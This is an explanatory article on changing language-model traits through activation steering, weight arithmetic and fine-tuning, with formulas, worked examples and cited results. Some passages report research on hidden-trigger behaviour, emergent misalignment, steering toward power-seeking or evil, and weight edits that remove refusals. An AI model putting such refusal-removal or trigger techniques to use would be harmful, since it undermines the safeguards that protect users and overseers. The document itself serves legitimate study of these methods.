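# Changing a language model's traits through its weights or its activations: persistence, generalization and side effects

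## Traits, weights and activations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat models have traits, meaning dispositions that show across many different prompts, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), honesty, brevity and a tendency to invent facts. Developers can change a trait in a trained model by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by adding or subtracting differences between the stored numbers, or weights, of related models. They can also keep the weights fixed and alter the intermediate results, or activations, while the model runs (activation steering). Any of these methods can make a model less sycophantic in an immediate test, but they differ in how long the change lasts, how far it reaches beyond the examples that produced it, and what else it disturbs. These differences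 matter most for traits that affect safety.

### One prompt through a transformer

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that people should eat nothing but dessert and asks for its opinion. The chatbot is almost certainly a transformer, a neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. Software first splits the message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. That vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the stream instead of overwriting it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends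 it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

A language model's weights are the stored numbers that define it. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes anew for each token, including the residual stream. GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, has 1.5 billion weights, but its residual stream has only 1,600 numbers per token.

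The dessert question comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, in which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested a version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion weights. When they added a vector to the residual stream at layer 13, the model called the all-dessert diet a great idea. When they subtracted the same vector, the model declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat. The weights were identical in both runs. A middle layer was a reasonable choice because activations for answers that show a behaviour begin to separate from those for answers that do not about a third of the way through the layers. For refusals, the separation appeared abruptly at layer 10.

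### Scoring a trait

"Trait" has no precise definition. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, note that researchers use "trait", "persona", "role" and "character" more or less interchangeably. Their paper defines a trait as a behavioural disposition specified by a plain-language description and a scoring rubric, so in practice the rubric determines what counts as the trait. Their rubric for sycophancy covers telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes sycophancy as excessive agreeableness, which a model could show without saying anything false. Two results on sycophancy may therefore concern somewhat different behaviours.

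A second language model, the judge, usually does the scoring. In the set-up of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the model under test responds to 20 neutral prompts ten times each, and the judge rates the trait in every response from 0 (absent) to 100 (strongly present) or marks the response as a refusal. A separate instruction has the judge rate coherence, meaning whether the text makes sense in context, also from 0 to 100. Without this check, a model whose output has broken down can be mistaken for one whose trait has changed. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant review that has collapsed into "food food wonderful ???", which still contains praise but is no longer a review.

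Papers define these scores differently even when they use the same names. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) limits coherence to qualities such as fluency, logic, grammar and relevance. *Steering at the Source* also counts the absence of hallucinations, so an intervention that makes a model invent facts lowers its coherence score by definition. To score honesty, the judge in the first paper receives the true answer along with the question and the reply, because a false reply can be as fluent as a true one.

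Judges agree well with people on clear cases. In a study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, human raters agreed with the judge in 91% of comparisons, but each comparison paired an answer the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. *PERSONA* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.91 between judge scores and expert ratings on 200 answers chosen to span the whole range. Panickssery and colleagues caution that scores can shift with the wording of the judge's instructions. A fall from 80 to 20 is solid evidence that a trait has changed, but small differences, such as a fall from 40 to 36, are weak evidence.

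Capability needs separate tests, which researchers run before and after the intervention to measure the difference. MMLU measures general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like format. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

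### Three ways to change a trait

Activation steering starts from contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and candid answers. The researcher records the model's activations on both sets and subtracts the candid average from the sycophantic one. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model writes makes its replies more sycophantic, subtracting it makes them less so, and a multiplier sets the strength. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "persona vector" for a vector of this kind that represents a character trait. The technique depends on traits corresponding roughly to directions in activation space. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this correspondence need not be exact or universal for steering to work, only stable enough to exploit. The model returns to its original behaviour when the operator stops applying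 the vector, unless someone has written the operation permanently into the weight matrices, which is called embedded steering.

Weight arithmetic edits the model's weights directly. A researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on sycophantic answers, then subtracts the original weights from the copy's. The difference is a task vector, and subtracting it from the original weights should make the model less sycophantic. Contrastive weight steering uses two copies, one trained towards sycophancy and one towards its opposite, and edits the model with the difference between their weights. Whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the training examples, should largely cancel out.

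In fine-tuning, the most familiar option, the developer continues training the model on chosen data, such as replies that politely disagree when the user is wrong, and keeps the new weights. LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small addition to them. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides current practice into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning on people's judgements of which answer is better, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Preference training may cause sycophancy. Panickssery and colleagues suggest viewing sycophancy as the result of a model learning to sound good to the user instead of learning the intended goal. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far beyond what its examples cover. In the most notorious case, emergent misalignment,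 training on a narrow set of bad answers produces broad misbehaviour.

### Where the methods came from

Researchers were doing arithmetic on networks' internal numbers before chatbots. Ostermann and colleagues trace the practice to image generators of the 2010s and to the "sentiment neuron" of 2017. In the image generators, researchers changed a facial expression by moving along one direction in the network's internal space. The sentiment neuron was a single unit that changed the mood of generated text when researchers fixed its value.

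Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, applied the idea to weights and showed that task vectors could be added to combine skills, negated to remove them, or combined into analogies. For example, they took the difference between task vectors from two kinds of unlabelled reviews and added it to a vector for judging sentiment in one kind, which improved sentiment judgements on the other. Their test closest to a trait was on toxicity. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic, and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did somewhat worse on both measures (1.8% and 17.2). A cruder method, training the model to become worse at predicting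 toxic text, eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion, and the model no longer produced usable language. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods that grew out of this work, attributes the success of such simple arithmetic to the models' shared starting point, since copies fine-tuned from one model tend to stay in the same region of low error and mixtures of their weights therefore still function.

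*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation steering in its current form. Earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors through computationally intensive optimization. Turner's group instead ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between their activations. With that vector added, GPT-2-XL continued a sentence beginning "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, put wedding-related words into more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it.

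A vector made from a single pair of prompts is noisy, and Panickssery and colleagues (often cited in later papers as Rimsky) found the technique unreliable across behaviours. Their version, contrastive activation addition, averages over 290 to 1,000 pairs for each behaviour. The two prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, so most of what is irrelevant to the behaviour cancels out. They built vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal, and added them at every token after the user's prompt. Making each vector took under five minutes on a single graphics processor.

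### Persistence, generalization and side effects

Persistence is how much of a trait change remains after more text, contrary prompts or further training. It has to be measured in behaviour, because an edit can remain in the weights but lose much of its effect. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited models' weights to stop them from refusing requests, then trained the models further. Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect on average and preference training only 2%, although the edit itself remained almost unchanged in the weights.

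Generalization is how far the change reaches beyond the examples used to produce it, such as from multiple-choice questions to free conversation. A side effect is any unintended change, in capability, coherence, refusal or another trait. Side effects are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about fifty behaviours in each of three models and scored 67 behaviours for changes. They found a significant effect in 33–50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested.

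A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiple-choice data to steer Llama 2 7B Chat and to fine-tune it, then tested both methods on held-out multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions.

| Intervention against sycophancy | Probability of the sycophantic multiple-choice answer | Sycophancy of free-text answers (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
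| None | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Subtracting the sycophancy vector | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning on non-sycophantic answers | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than steering on multiple-choice questions, the format it was trained on, but changed nothing in free text. Steering's smaller effect carried over to free text. Fine-tuning is more persistent, at least at first, because the model keeps its change with no further effort, whereas a steered model needs the vector in every run. Steering also reduced accuracy. In the larger 13-billion-weight model, subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the right answer on a two-option version of MMLU from 0.63 to 0.58. Since guessing earns 0.50, the model lost more than a third of its margin over chance, though the paper calls the effect on capabilities minimal.

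These numbers illustrate the distinction but are not enough to show which method is better. The free-text test had only 50 prompts, the unmodified model was barely sycophantic on it, and the researchers did not tune their fine-tuning settings. Oddly, steering by adding the sycophancy vector made free text more sycophantic but slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic multiple-choice answer.

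### Comparing methods at equal strength

All of these interventions can be made stronger or weaker. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight updates, and found similar curves for all three. The pull towards the target rises roughly in proportion to the strength and then levels off, while the ability to give a valid answer peaks near zero strength and declines in both directions. A weak setting of a poor method can therefore look safer than a strong setting of a good one. Suppose method A lowers a sycophancy score from 60 to 20 and MMLU by four points, while method B lowers sycophancy from 60 to 50 and MMLU by two. B does less damage but is the worse method, because it reduces sycophancy by only five points for each MMLU point lost, compared with ten for A.

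The same steering vector can look slightly better than prompting or half as good, depending on how coherent its answers are required to be. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) adjusted each method's multiplier until answers reached a fixed coherence score before measuring the trait score. On Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, an ordinary steering vector scored 74.8 at a coherence of 80. Prompting, which means telling the model to adopt the trait, scored 71.6 with more coherent answers. At that higher coherence, the steering vector scored 34.8.

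For this reason *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats a steering result as incomplete unless it covers a range of strengths, the behaviours meant to stay unchanged, and general capability. Which method wins can also depend on what the comparison holds equal. At matched coherence, the best method of Heyman and Vandeputte, which intervenes at every layer and varies its strength from token to token, beat prompting on all three models they tried. But coherence scores do not measure whether a model can still do mathematics. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, included that method among 23 and measured a much wider set of losses, including losses in knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to misuse. On both models they tested, no form of activation steering expressed its target more strongly than prompting without doing more damage overall.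 The two findings do not strictly conflict, because the targets in this second study were not character traits but 500 concepts drawn from a catalogue of one model family's internal features.

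## How each method alters the model's computation

Most of a transformer's arithmetic is multiplying vectors by weight matrices and adding up the results. Activation steering, weight arithmetic and fine-tuning all change those results. A basic steering vector makes the same change for every input, while the effect of a weight change depends on the input. Many of the practical differences between the methods follow from this contrast, though it is less sharp in real models than in the algebra.

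### Extracting a persona vector

Chen and colleagues' procedure turns a plain-language description of a trait into a direction in activation space. Several groups have since reimplemented it with small variations. For sycophancy it runs as follows:

1. The researcher writes two opposing system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message. One tells the model to flatter the user and agree with everything, and the other tells it to give its candid view.
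2. The model answers the same questions under both prompts. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait, while *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses 40 and samples three answers to each.
3. A judge model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researcher discards the failures. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair only if the answer meant to show the trait scores at least 50 and its counterpart scores below 50.
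4. The researcher runs the remaining answers through the model, records the residual stream at every layer, and averages it over all the tokens of each answer.
5. At each layer, the researcher subtracts the mean for the candid answers from the mean for the sycophantic ones.
6. The researcher chooses a layer at which to add the resulting vector, and a coefficient to multiply it by.

The fifth step in symbols is

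v = mean of h(x) over D⁺ − mean of h(x) over D⁻

where D⁺ and D⁻ are the two sets of answers and h(x) is the average activation for answer x at the layer in question. To steer the model, the operator replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with h + αv, where α is the coefficient.

The averaging in the fourth step reflects the idea in *SYNC* (2026) that a persona is expressed across a whole response rather than in any single token. Subtracting paired answers does not remove every irrelevant difference. If the sycophantic answers are also longer or contain more exclamation marks, the vector will include those differences too.

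Researchers choose the layer in different ways. *Persona Matters* uses one layer per model, at about half its depth, for every trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* uses layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B because the effects there were stable and easy to interpret. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering* tries many layers at a coefficient of 2 and picks the one with the strongest trait expression among those that keep coherence at 50 out of 100 or above. That threshold is low, so the rule favours strong effects over coherent output. Coefficients are hard to compare between papers because some groups multiply the raw difference of means, whose length varies with the trait and layer, while Glass and colleagues first scale the vector to length 1.

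Extraction works only if the model can produce both kinds of answer. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits in two models and steered with coefficients from 0 to 2.5. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and its score, averaged over the layers they tried, rose by at least 10 points at the highest coefficient. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, compared with 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the others, including all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, already scored 70 or more, which left little room for an increase. With "evil" in the system prompt, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples, so D⁺ was empty and there was no vector to compute. Zeng and colleagues instead used a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model. They only added vectors,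 so their counts do not measure how well subtracting a vector would suppress a trait.

### A common formula

The linear layers of a transformer multiply an input vector h by a weight matrix W and add a fixed vector b, called the bias. Xu and colleagues express all three kinds of intervention as changes to this step:

h′ = (W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb)

Here h′ is the layer's output, ΔW and Δb are the changes to the matrix and the bias, and m is the strength. Fine-tuning a layer can change both W and b. LoRA usually changes only W, and restricts ΔW to a product BA of two thin matrices. A steering vector v changes only b, since adding mv to the output is the same as adding it to the bias.

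| Intervention | Change to the layer's output | Numbers to choose in a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the layer | m(ΔWh + Δb) | 16,781,312 |
| LoRA of rank 8 | mBAh | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | mΔb | 4,096 |

Weight arithmetic also fits the formula, with the task vector or the contrastive difference as ΔW. For a task vector, m = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and a negative m moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

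The formula covers one layer at a time. Full fine-tuning and weight arithmetic usually change many layers at once, and because the steps between layers are not linear, the combined effect is not simply the sum of the effects of each layer's change. A steering vector is also not exactly a bias if the operator adds it only to some tokens, such as those after the user's prompt, because a bias applies to every token.

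Two interventions of the same form can also have very different effects. Xu and colleagues compared vectors made by difference of means, the family to which persona vectors belong, with vectors they trained by gradient descent, the usual method for fitting weights. On questions that measure psychopathic tendencies, the unmodified Gemma-2-9B chose the target answer 50% of the time. It did so 53% of the time with the difference-of-means vector, 97–99% with trained vectors, and 100% with changes to its weights. The gap between the two kinds of vector was smaller for power-seeking in free text, where the unmodified model scored 1.87 out of 4, difference of means 2.95, and trained vectors 3.30–3.62. In these tests, how the researchers obtained the vector mattered more than whether they changed weights or activations.

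### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the first representing flattery and the second representing French. Let the layer pass its input through unchanged, so that W is the identity matrix and b is zero. The steering vector v = (0.5, 0) adds half a unit of flattery. For comparison, take a weight update that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.5 and adds the result to the first coordinate of the output:

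ΔW = [0.5 0; 0 0]

This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie along a single direction, that of v. But the size of each output depends on the first coordinate of the input.

| Input | Output with steering | Output with the weight update |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): flattering | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| (0, 1): French, neutral | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0): blunt | (−0.5, 0) | (−1.5, 0) |

Steering and the weight update have the same effect on the first input. On the second, steering adds flattery to an activation that had none, while the weight update changes nothing. On the third, steering makes the blunt activation less blunt, while the weight update makes it more blunt. A test set containing only inputs like the first would not show these differences.

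A different weight update could make the model flattering only in French by adding half the second coordinate to the first. Fine-tuning can learn this kind of condition, which a constant vector added at the same layer cannot express.

In practice, however, fine-tuning often learns to add a nearly constant vector to the activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks where models generalize surprisingly far from their training data. In one task, a model trained to pick risky options in multiple-choice questions also comes to describe itself as risk-seeking. The researchers trained LoRA on a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. The 40 vectors almost always pointed in nearly the same or nearly the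 opposite direction. Steering vectors trained from scratch generalized as well as LoRA or better on these tasks, except on one with a hidden trigger, where both methods generalized poorly.

The two-dimensional example suggests how a weight update can add nearly the same vector for every input. If every input had a third coordinate equal to 1, an update that depended only on that coordinate would add exactly the same vector each time. A weight update behaves more like steering when the part of the input it depends on varies less. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026), for example, applies this idea in reverse, using a layer's average input to turn a steering vector into a weight edit without training.

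Conversely, a constant vector can have conditional effects, because later layers process it together with the rest of the input. In the task with the hidden trigger, Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when the trigger appeared in the prompt. They added the same vector at the last token every time, yet the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. The effect disappeared when they restored the original attention queries (the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a token draws on) in all later layers. This suggests that the vector changed how the last token responded to the trigger, though the team calls the evidence for this mechanism preliminary.

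*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) extends the comparison to mathematics. Trained steering vectors produced most of the improvement that full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning did, and in most cases LoRA closed the remaining gap. The paper explains this by assuming that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. The results are consistent with that assumption but do not test it directly.

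### When a weight change matches an activation shift

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when steering can reproduce fine-tuning in a feed-forward block. In its simplest form, such a block computes

y = W₂φ(W₁h)

where φ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

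Suppose an operator shifts the input by a small amount Δh. If we ignore terms that shrink with the square of the shift, the output changes by

W₂[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ W₁Δh]

where φ′ is the slope of φ and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If a developer instead makes small changes to the two matrices, the output changes by

W₂[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ (ΔW₁)h] + (ΔW₂)φ(W₁h)

The first part has the same form as the steering expression, and the two are equal wherever W₁Δh equals (ΔW₁)h. This is the first-order equivalence. Most current models use a block with an additional matrix, but the comparison gives the same result.

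A weight change is equivalent to a shift that varies with the input, so in general no fixed vector will match it. For example, let W₁ = 2 and W₂ = 3 be single numbers instead of matrices, and let φ be ReLU. An input of 1 gives an output of 6. Shifting the input to 1.1 gives 6.6, and so does raising W₁ to 2.2. For an input of 2, the same shift raises the output from 12 to 12.6, but the same weight change raises it to 13.2. To match the weight change on both inputs, the shift must be 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. In a real block, even a varying shift may not match exactly, because W₁ usually has more outputs than inputs, so there may be no Δh that satisfies the equation.

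The equivalence also fails when changes are large enough to cross a bend in φ. With an input of −0.05, the original block outputs zero. Steering by adding 0.1 makes the input positive and the output 0.3, but raising W₁ to 2.2 leaves the output at zero. The first-order formula predicts no change in either case, which is wrong for steering. Adila and colleagues note that their result is local and may fail when perturbations are large.

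A shift before the block cannot in general reproduce the term (ΔW₂)φ(W₁h), which has no counterpart in the steering expression. Steering after the block can, because it adds directly to the output. Adila and colleagues intervene after the block's output has rejoined the residual stream, where the intervention can also account for the attention step's contribution. In a Llama model, the feed-forward output made up only 40–70% of the magnitude of the combined result, depending on the layer.

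Interventions at this position in every layer came within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average across six reasoning benchmarks, while training about 0.04% as many parameters. These interventions were small trained modules whose output depends on h, not fixed vectors. Training one fixed vector per layer instead increased the average shortfall to between 1.7 and 4.7 points, depending on the model. Both results measure task accuracy, so they provide little evidence of how well either version would change a trait.

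#### What each method cannot express

A feed-forward block adds its output F(x) to its input x, giving x + F(x). Retraining only the block's output matrix changes F(x) but not x. Steering after the addition acts on the sum, so it cannot treat x and F(x) separately.

If the inputs are again single numbers and F is ReLU, an input of 1 gives 1 + 1 = 2, and an input of −1 gives −1 + 0 = −1. The desired outputs in this example are 3 and −2.

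- Rescaling F cannot produce −2, because F is zero for the negative input.
- Rescaling the sum by 1.5 gives the desired 3 for the first input but −1.5 for the second. Adding a constant fails as well, since one output has to rise and the other has to fall.
- Halving F and then doubling the sum gives 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3 and 2 × (−1 + 0) = −2, as desired.

Adila and colleagues prove a general version of this result, provided that nothing in F changes except its output matrix. Full fine-tuning can also change the rest of F and every other layer. In their experiments, training weights and activations together helped only some of the time. Both parts tended to learn the same thing, so the team forced them to use perpendicular directions. Joint training then had the best or equal best score in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

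#### Turning a weight change into a vector

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) used the first-order approximation to convert LoRA updates into steering vectors. They calculated how fast a layer's activations change as the update's strength rises from zero, then used the average of this rate over many inputs as the steering vector.

In the two-dimensional example, the weight update adds (0.5, 0) to the flattering input and nothing to the French one. The method averages these changes to (0.25, 0), which is half of what the first input should receive and too much for the second. It also introduces a second error if the activations don't change in proportion to strength. Kunda and colleagues derived a bound on this error that grows with the square of the strength.

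The tests covered three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language), separately and in combination, in three small models. Vectors derived directly from LoRA updates produced the requested styles 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for contrastive activation addition and 30.3% for the best existing steering method. Most of the advantage came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the new method scored 55.4% and its best competitor 25.4%. On Gemma-4-E2B, the figures were 31.8% and 31.3%.

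Adding the LoRA updates to the weights worked much better, at 78.2%. The weight changes covered every layer while the vectors acted at only one, so the whole gap can't be attributed to what the conversion loses.

### Writing steering into the weights

Embedded steering is possible only for some operations, and Glass and colleagues set out the algebra. Let d be a direction of length 1 that represents a trait. The number dᵀh, called the projection of h onto d, measures how much of the trait an activation h contains. Projection steering removes that component:

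h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

If the activation comes from multiplying a matrix W by some earlier vector z, then h = Wz, and substituting gives

h′ = Wz − ddᵀWz = (W − ddᵀW)z

An operator can therefore replace W with W − ddᵀW once and get the same result on every run. The edit must cover every matrix that adds to the residual stream, typically the token embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward steps. Otherwise the unedited matrices would add the component along d back.

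A factor a between 0 and 1 makes the removal partial, giving W − a·ddᵀW. Reversing the sign gives W + a·ddᵀW, which amplifies the component. The weight update in the two-dimensional example was an amplification with d = (1, 0) and a = 0.5. It did not change the neutral input, which had no flattery to amplify, and it made the blunt input blunter. Amplification cannot introduce a trait that is absent from the activations. When Glass and colleagues doubled the relevant component in every layer to make models briefer, the output degenerated. They then tuned the strength separately for each layer, and average response length fell from 108 tokens to 61.

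Adding a constant vector v to a layer's output Wz gives Wz + v, which contains v even when z is zero. No change to W alone can achieve that. Glass and colleagues conclude that an operator cannot absorb a constant offset into the weights, but the offset fits exactly into the layer's bias b, if it has one. Many current models, including the Llama family, have no biases in these layers. An operator could add them, but this would change the model's architecture, and software that expects the standard version might not run it.

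A full projection sets the trait's component to zero for every input, so it removes bluntness along with flattery if both lie on the same line. Subtracting a vector can push a neutral activation to the opposite side. Projection may therefore be enough to stop a model from flattering, but making it actively critical requires subtraction or a different weight change.

Other operations change an activation only if it meets a condition. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes one that leaves an activation alone if its projection is already on the desired side of a boundary, and otherwise moves the projection to a target value. With a boundary of 0.5 and a target of 1.5 along the first axis, the activation (1, 0) would stay where it is and (0, 1) would become (1.5, 1). An ordinary steering vector would shift both. Because the rule involves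 a threshold, it cannot be folded into a single matrix or bias, so the operator has to apply it on every run.

### How strength affects preference and utility

The formulas describe what happens at the point of intervention. To find out how this affects the model's answers, Xu and colleagues varied the strength m and measured two quantities. For each question q they prepared two answers, A₊ with the target trait and A₋ without it, and calculated the probability that the model would produce each one. Preference compares the two probabilities:

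preference = log [P(A₊|q) / P(A₋|q)]

Utility compares their sum with the probability of everything else the model might write:

utility = log [(P(A₊|q) + P(A₋|q)) / (1 − P(A₊|q) − P(A₋|q))]

Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 before steering and 0.008 and 0.001 afterwards. Preference rises from 0.69 to 2.08 because the first answer was twice as likely as the second and is now eight times as likely. Utility falls from −3.48 to −4.70 because both answers have become less likely.

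Under this narrow definition, a steered model loses utility if it writes a third answer, even one that is just as good. The measure also differs from capability tests such as MMLU, so a fall in utility doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost knowledge or reasoning ability.

Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with questions about psychopathy and power-seeking, along with ten miscellaneous concepts. As described earlier, preference rose in a straight line and then flattened, while utility peaked near m = 0. Utility also levelled off far from zero, and in some cases a small change in m raised it slightly above its value at m = 0.

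*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) independently derived the proportional effect seen in the straight section, from the assumption that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in probability, so equal steps in strength have unequal effects on behaviour. Moving the log-odds from −4 to −2 raises the probability of the target answer from about 2% to 12%, while moving them from −1 to 1 raises it from 27% to 73%. A vector can therefore seem to have no effect at one strength and greatly change the model's behaviour at a slightly higher one. On five sets of yes-or-no questions about personas, a mathematical model that combined this effect with the number of examples in the prompt predicted held-out results from Llama-3.1-8B with a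 correlation of 0.98. Bigelow and colleagues restricted these tests to moderate strengths because the pattern broke down at large ones. Steering had no clear effect in some other models, including Phi-4-mini.

#### The off-manifold explanation

Xu and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for both curves. In their account, a model's activations come to occupy a small region of the available space during training, called a manifold, and later layers learn to process activations from this region. A modest push along a trait's direction changes the trait while keeping the activation close to the manifold. A larger push moves the activation too far from the manifold for later layers to process it reliably, and the output deteriorates.

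They express this with a validity factor D(m), which is close to 1 near the manifold and shrinks with distance from it:

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + c

utility = γD(m) + k

The Greek letters, c and k are constants fitted to the data, and D is fitted separately for each equation. At small strengths D is nearly constant, so preference follows the straight line αm + β. As D falls, it counteracts the growth of αm and the curve bends. Utility has no term that grows with m, so it rises and falls only with D.

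Xu and colleagues assume much of this account, including that the manifold exists, that later layers work less well the further an activation is from it, and that this distance accounts for most of the loss of utility. They chose the form of D for its convenient shape. They also leave αm out of the utility equation, reasoning that trait directions are usually almost perpendicular to the utility direction.

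They observed only the shape of the curves. Their equations fit these curves well, in most cases accounting for more than 95% of the variation, though one LoRA result on test data reached only 70%. But the preference equation has nine adjustable constants, including three in D for positive strengths and three for negative ones. An equation that flexible could fit many smooth curves, so a close fit is only weak evidence that distance from a manifold is the cause.

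A steering vector might also reduce utility because it overlaps with directions that the model needs for other purposes. In the two-dimensional example, a flattery vector of (0.5, 0.2) would add some French to every answer, however small the push. The assumption that trait and utility directions are perpendicular excludes this possibility, and the curves alone cannot show which explanation is correct. The operator should use weaker or better-targeted pushes if the cause is distance from the manifold, but a vector with less overlap if the cause is overlap.

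## Adding and subtracting weight differences

Weight arithmetic computes the ΔW in the common formula by subtracting one model's weights from another's, rather than by training the final model. The result is an ordinary model file that needs no extra components at run time. It remains uncertain how far a developer can scale, reverse or combine these differences before the model stops working properly, and whether adding a difference changes only the intended trait.

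### Task vectors

With θ₀ for the original weights and θ_T for those of a copy fine-tuned to show trait T, the task vector is

τ_T = θ_T − θ₀

Developers use it in three ways:

- Addition: θ₀ + mτ_T should show more of the trait.
- Negation: θ₀ − mτ_T should show less of it.
- Composition: θ₀ + m₁τ_T + m₂τ_U should show traits T and U together.

A developer can test the fine-tuned copy before adding its weight difference to a model, but subtracting that difference produces a model that nobody trained. Subtraction works only if moving the weights in the opposite direction has the opposite effect on behaviour, which held well enough for toxicity in the GPT-2 experiment by Ilharco's group. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) likewise subtracted the original model's weights from those of models fine-tuned on personality traits, then merged the resulting vectors.

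A task vector also contains everything else the copy learned. A copy trained on flattering replies may learn their length, layout and vocabulary, and subtracting the vector then pushes the model away from those as well.

### Contrastive weight steering

Contrastive weight steering should cancel most of this unwanted material. With θ₊ for the copy trained towards the trait and θ₋ for the copy trained towards its opposite, the edited weights are

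θ = θ₀ + k(θ₊ − θ₋)

Suppose a model has two weights, the first controlling flattery and the second controlling reply length. Training one copy on long flattering replies changes the weights by (0.3, 0.2), and training another on equally long candid replies changes them by (−0.3, 0.2). The first change is an ordinary task vector, and adding it to the model would affect reply length as well as flattery. Subtracting the second change from the first gives the contrastive difference, (0.6, 0), which affects only flattery.

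The cancellation is exact only if both copies learn the shared material in the same way. If the flattering replies are longer than the candid ones, the difference still includes a change in reply length. The subtraction also does not remove changes that are part of the trait, such as a loss of accuracy when a model agrees with false statements.

In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used the method to make models refuse particular kinds of harmful request. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same harmful prompts, one with refusals as the replies and the other with the openings of compliant replies. They computed the training error only on the replies, not on the prompts.

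They also tested whether editing fewer weights helps. They used an attribution method to find the parts of the feed-forward output matrices that most affected whether the model refused or complied, then trained only those parts in both copies, under 5% of the weights. The table shows how often two models refused requests about crime and harmless requests. Without any edit, the models refused at most 1.4% of the harmless requests.

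| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful / harmless refused | Gemma-3-4B: harmful / harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | 84.6% / 25.0% | 90.2% / 68.0% |
| Contrastive weight steering, feed-forward outputs | 86.0% / 15.4% | 83.0% / 3.0% |
| Contrastive weight steering, selected parts only | 83.6% / 2.6% | 90.8% / 2.8% |

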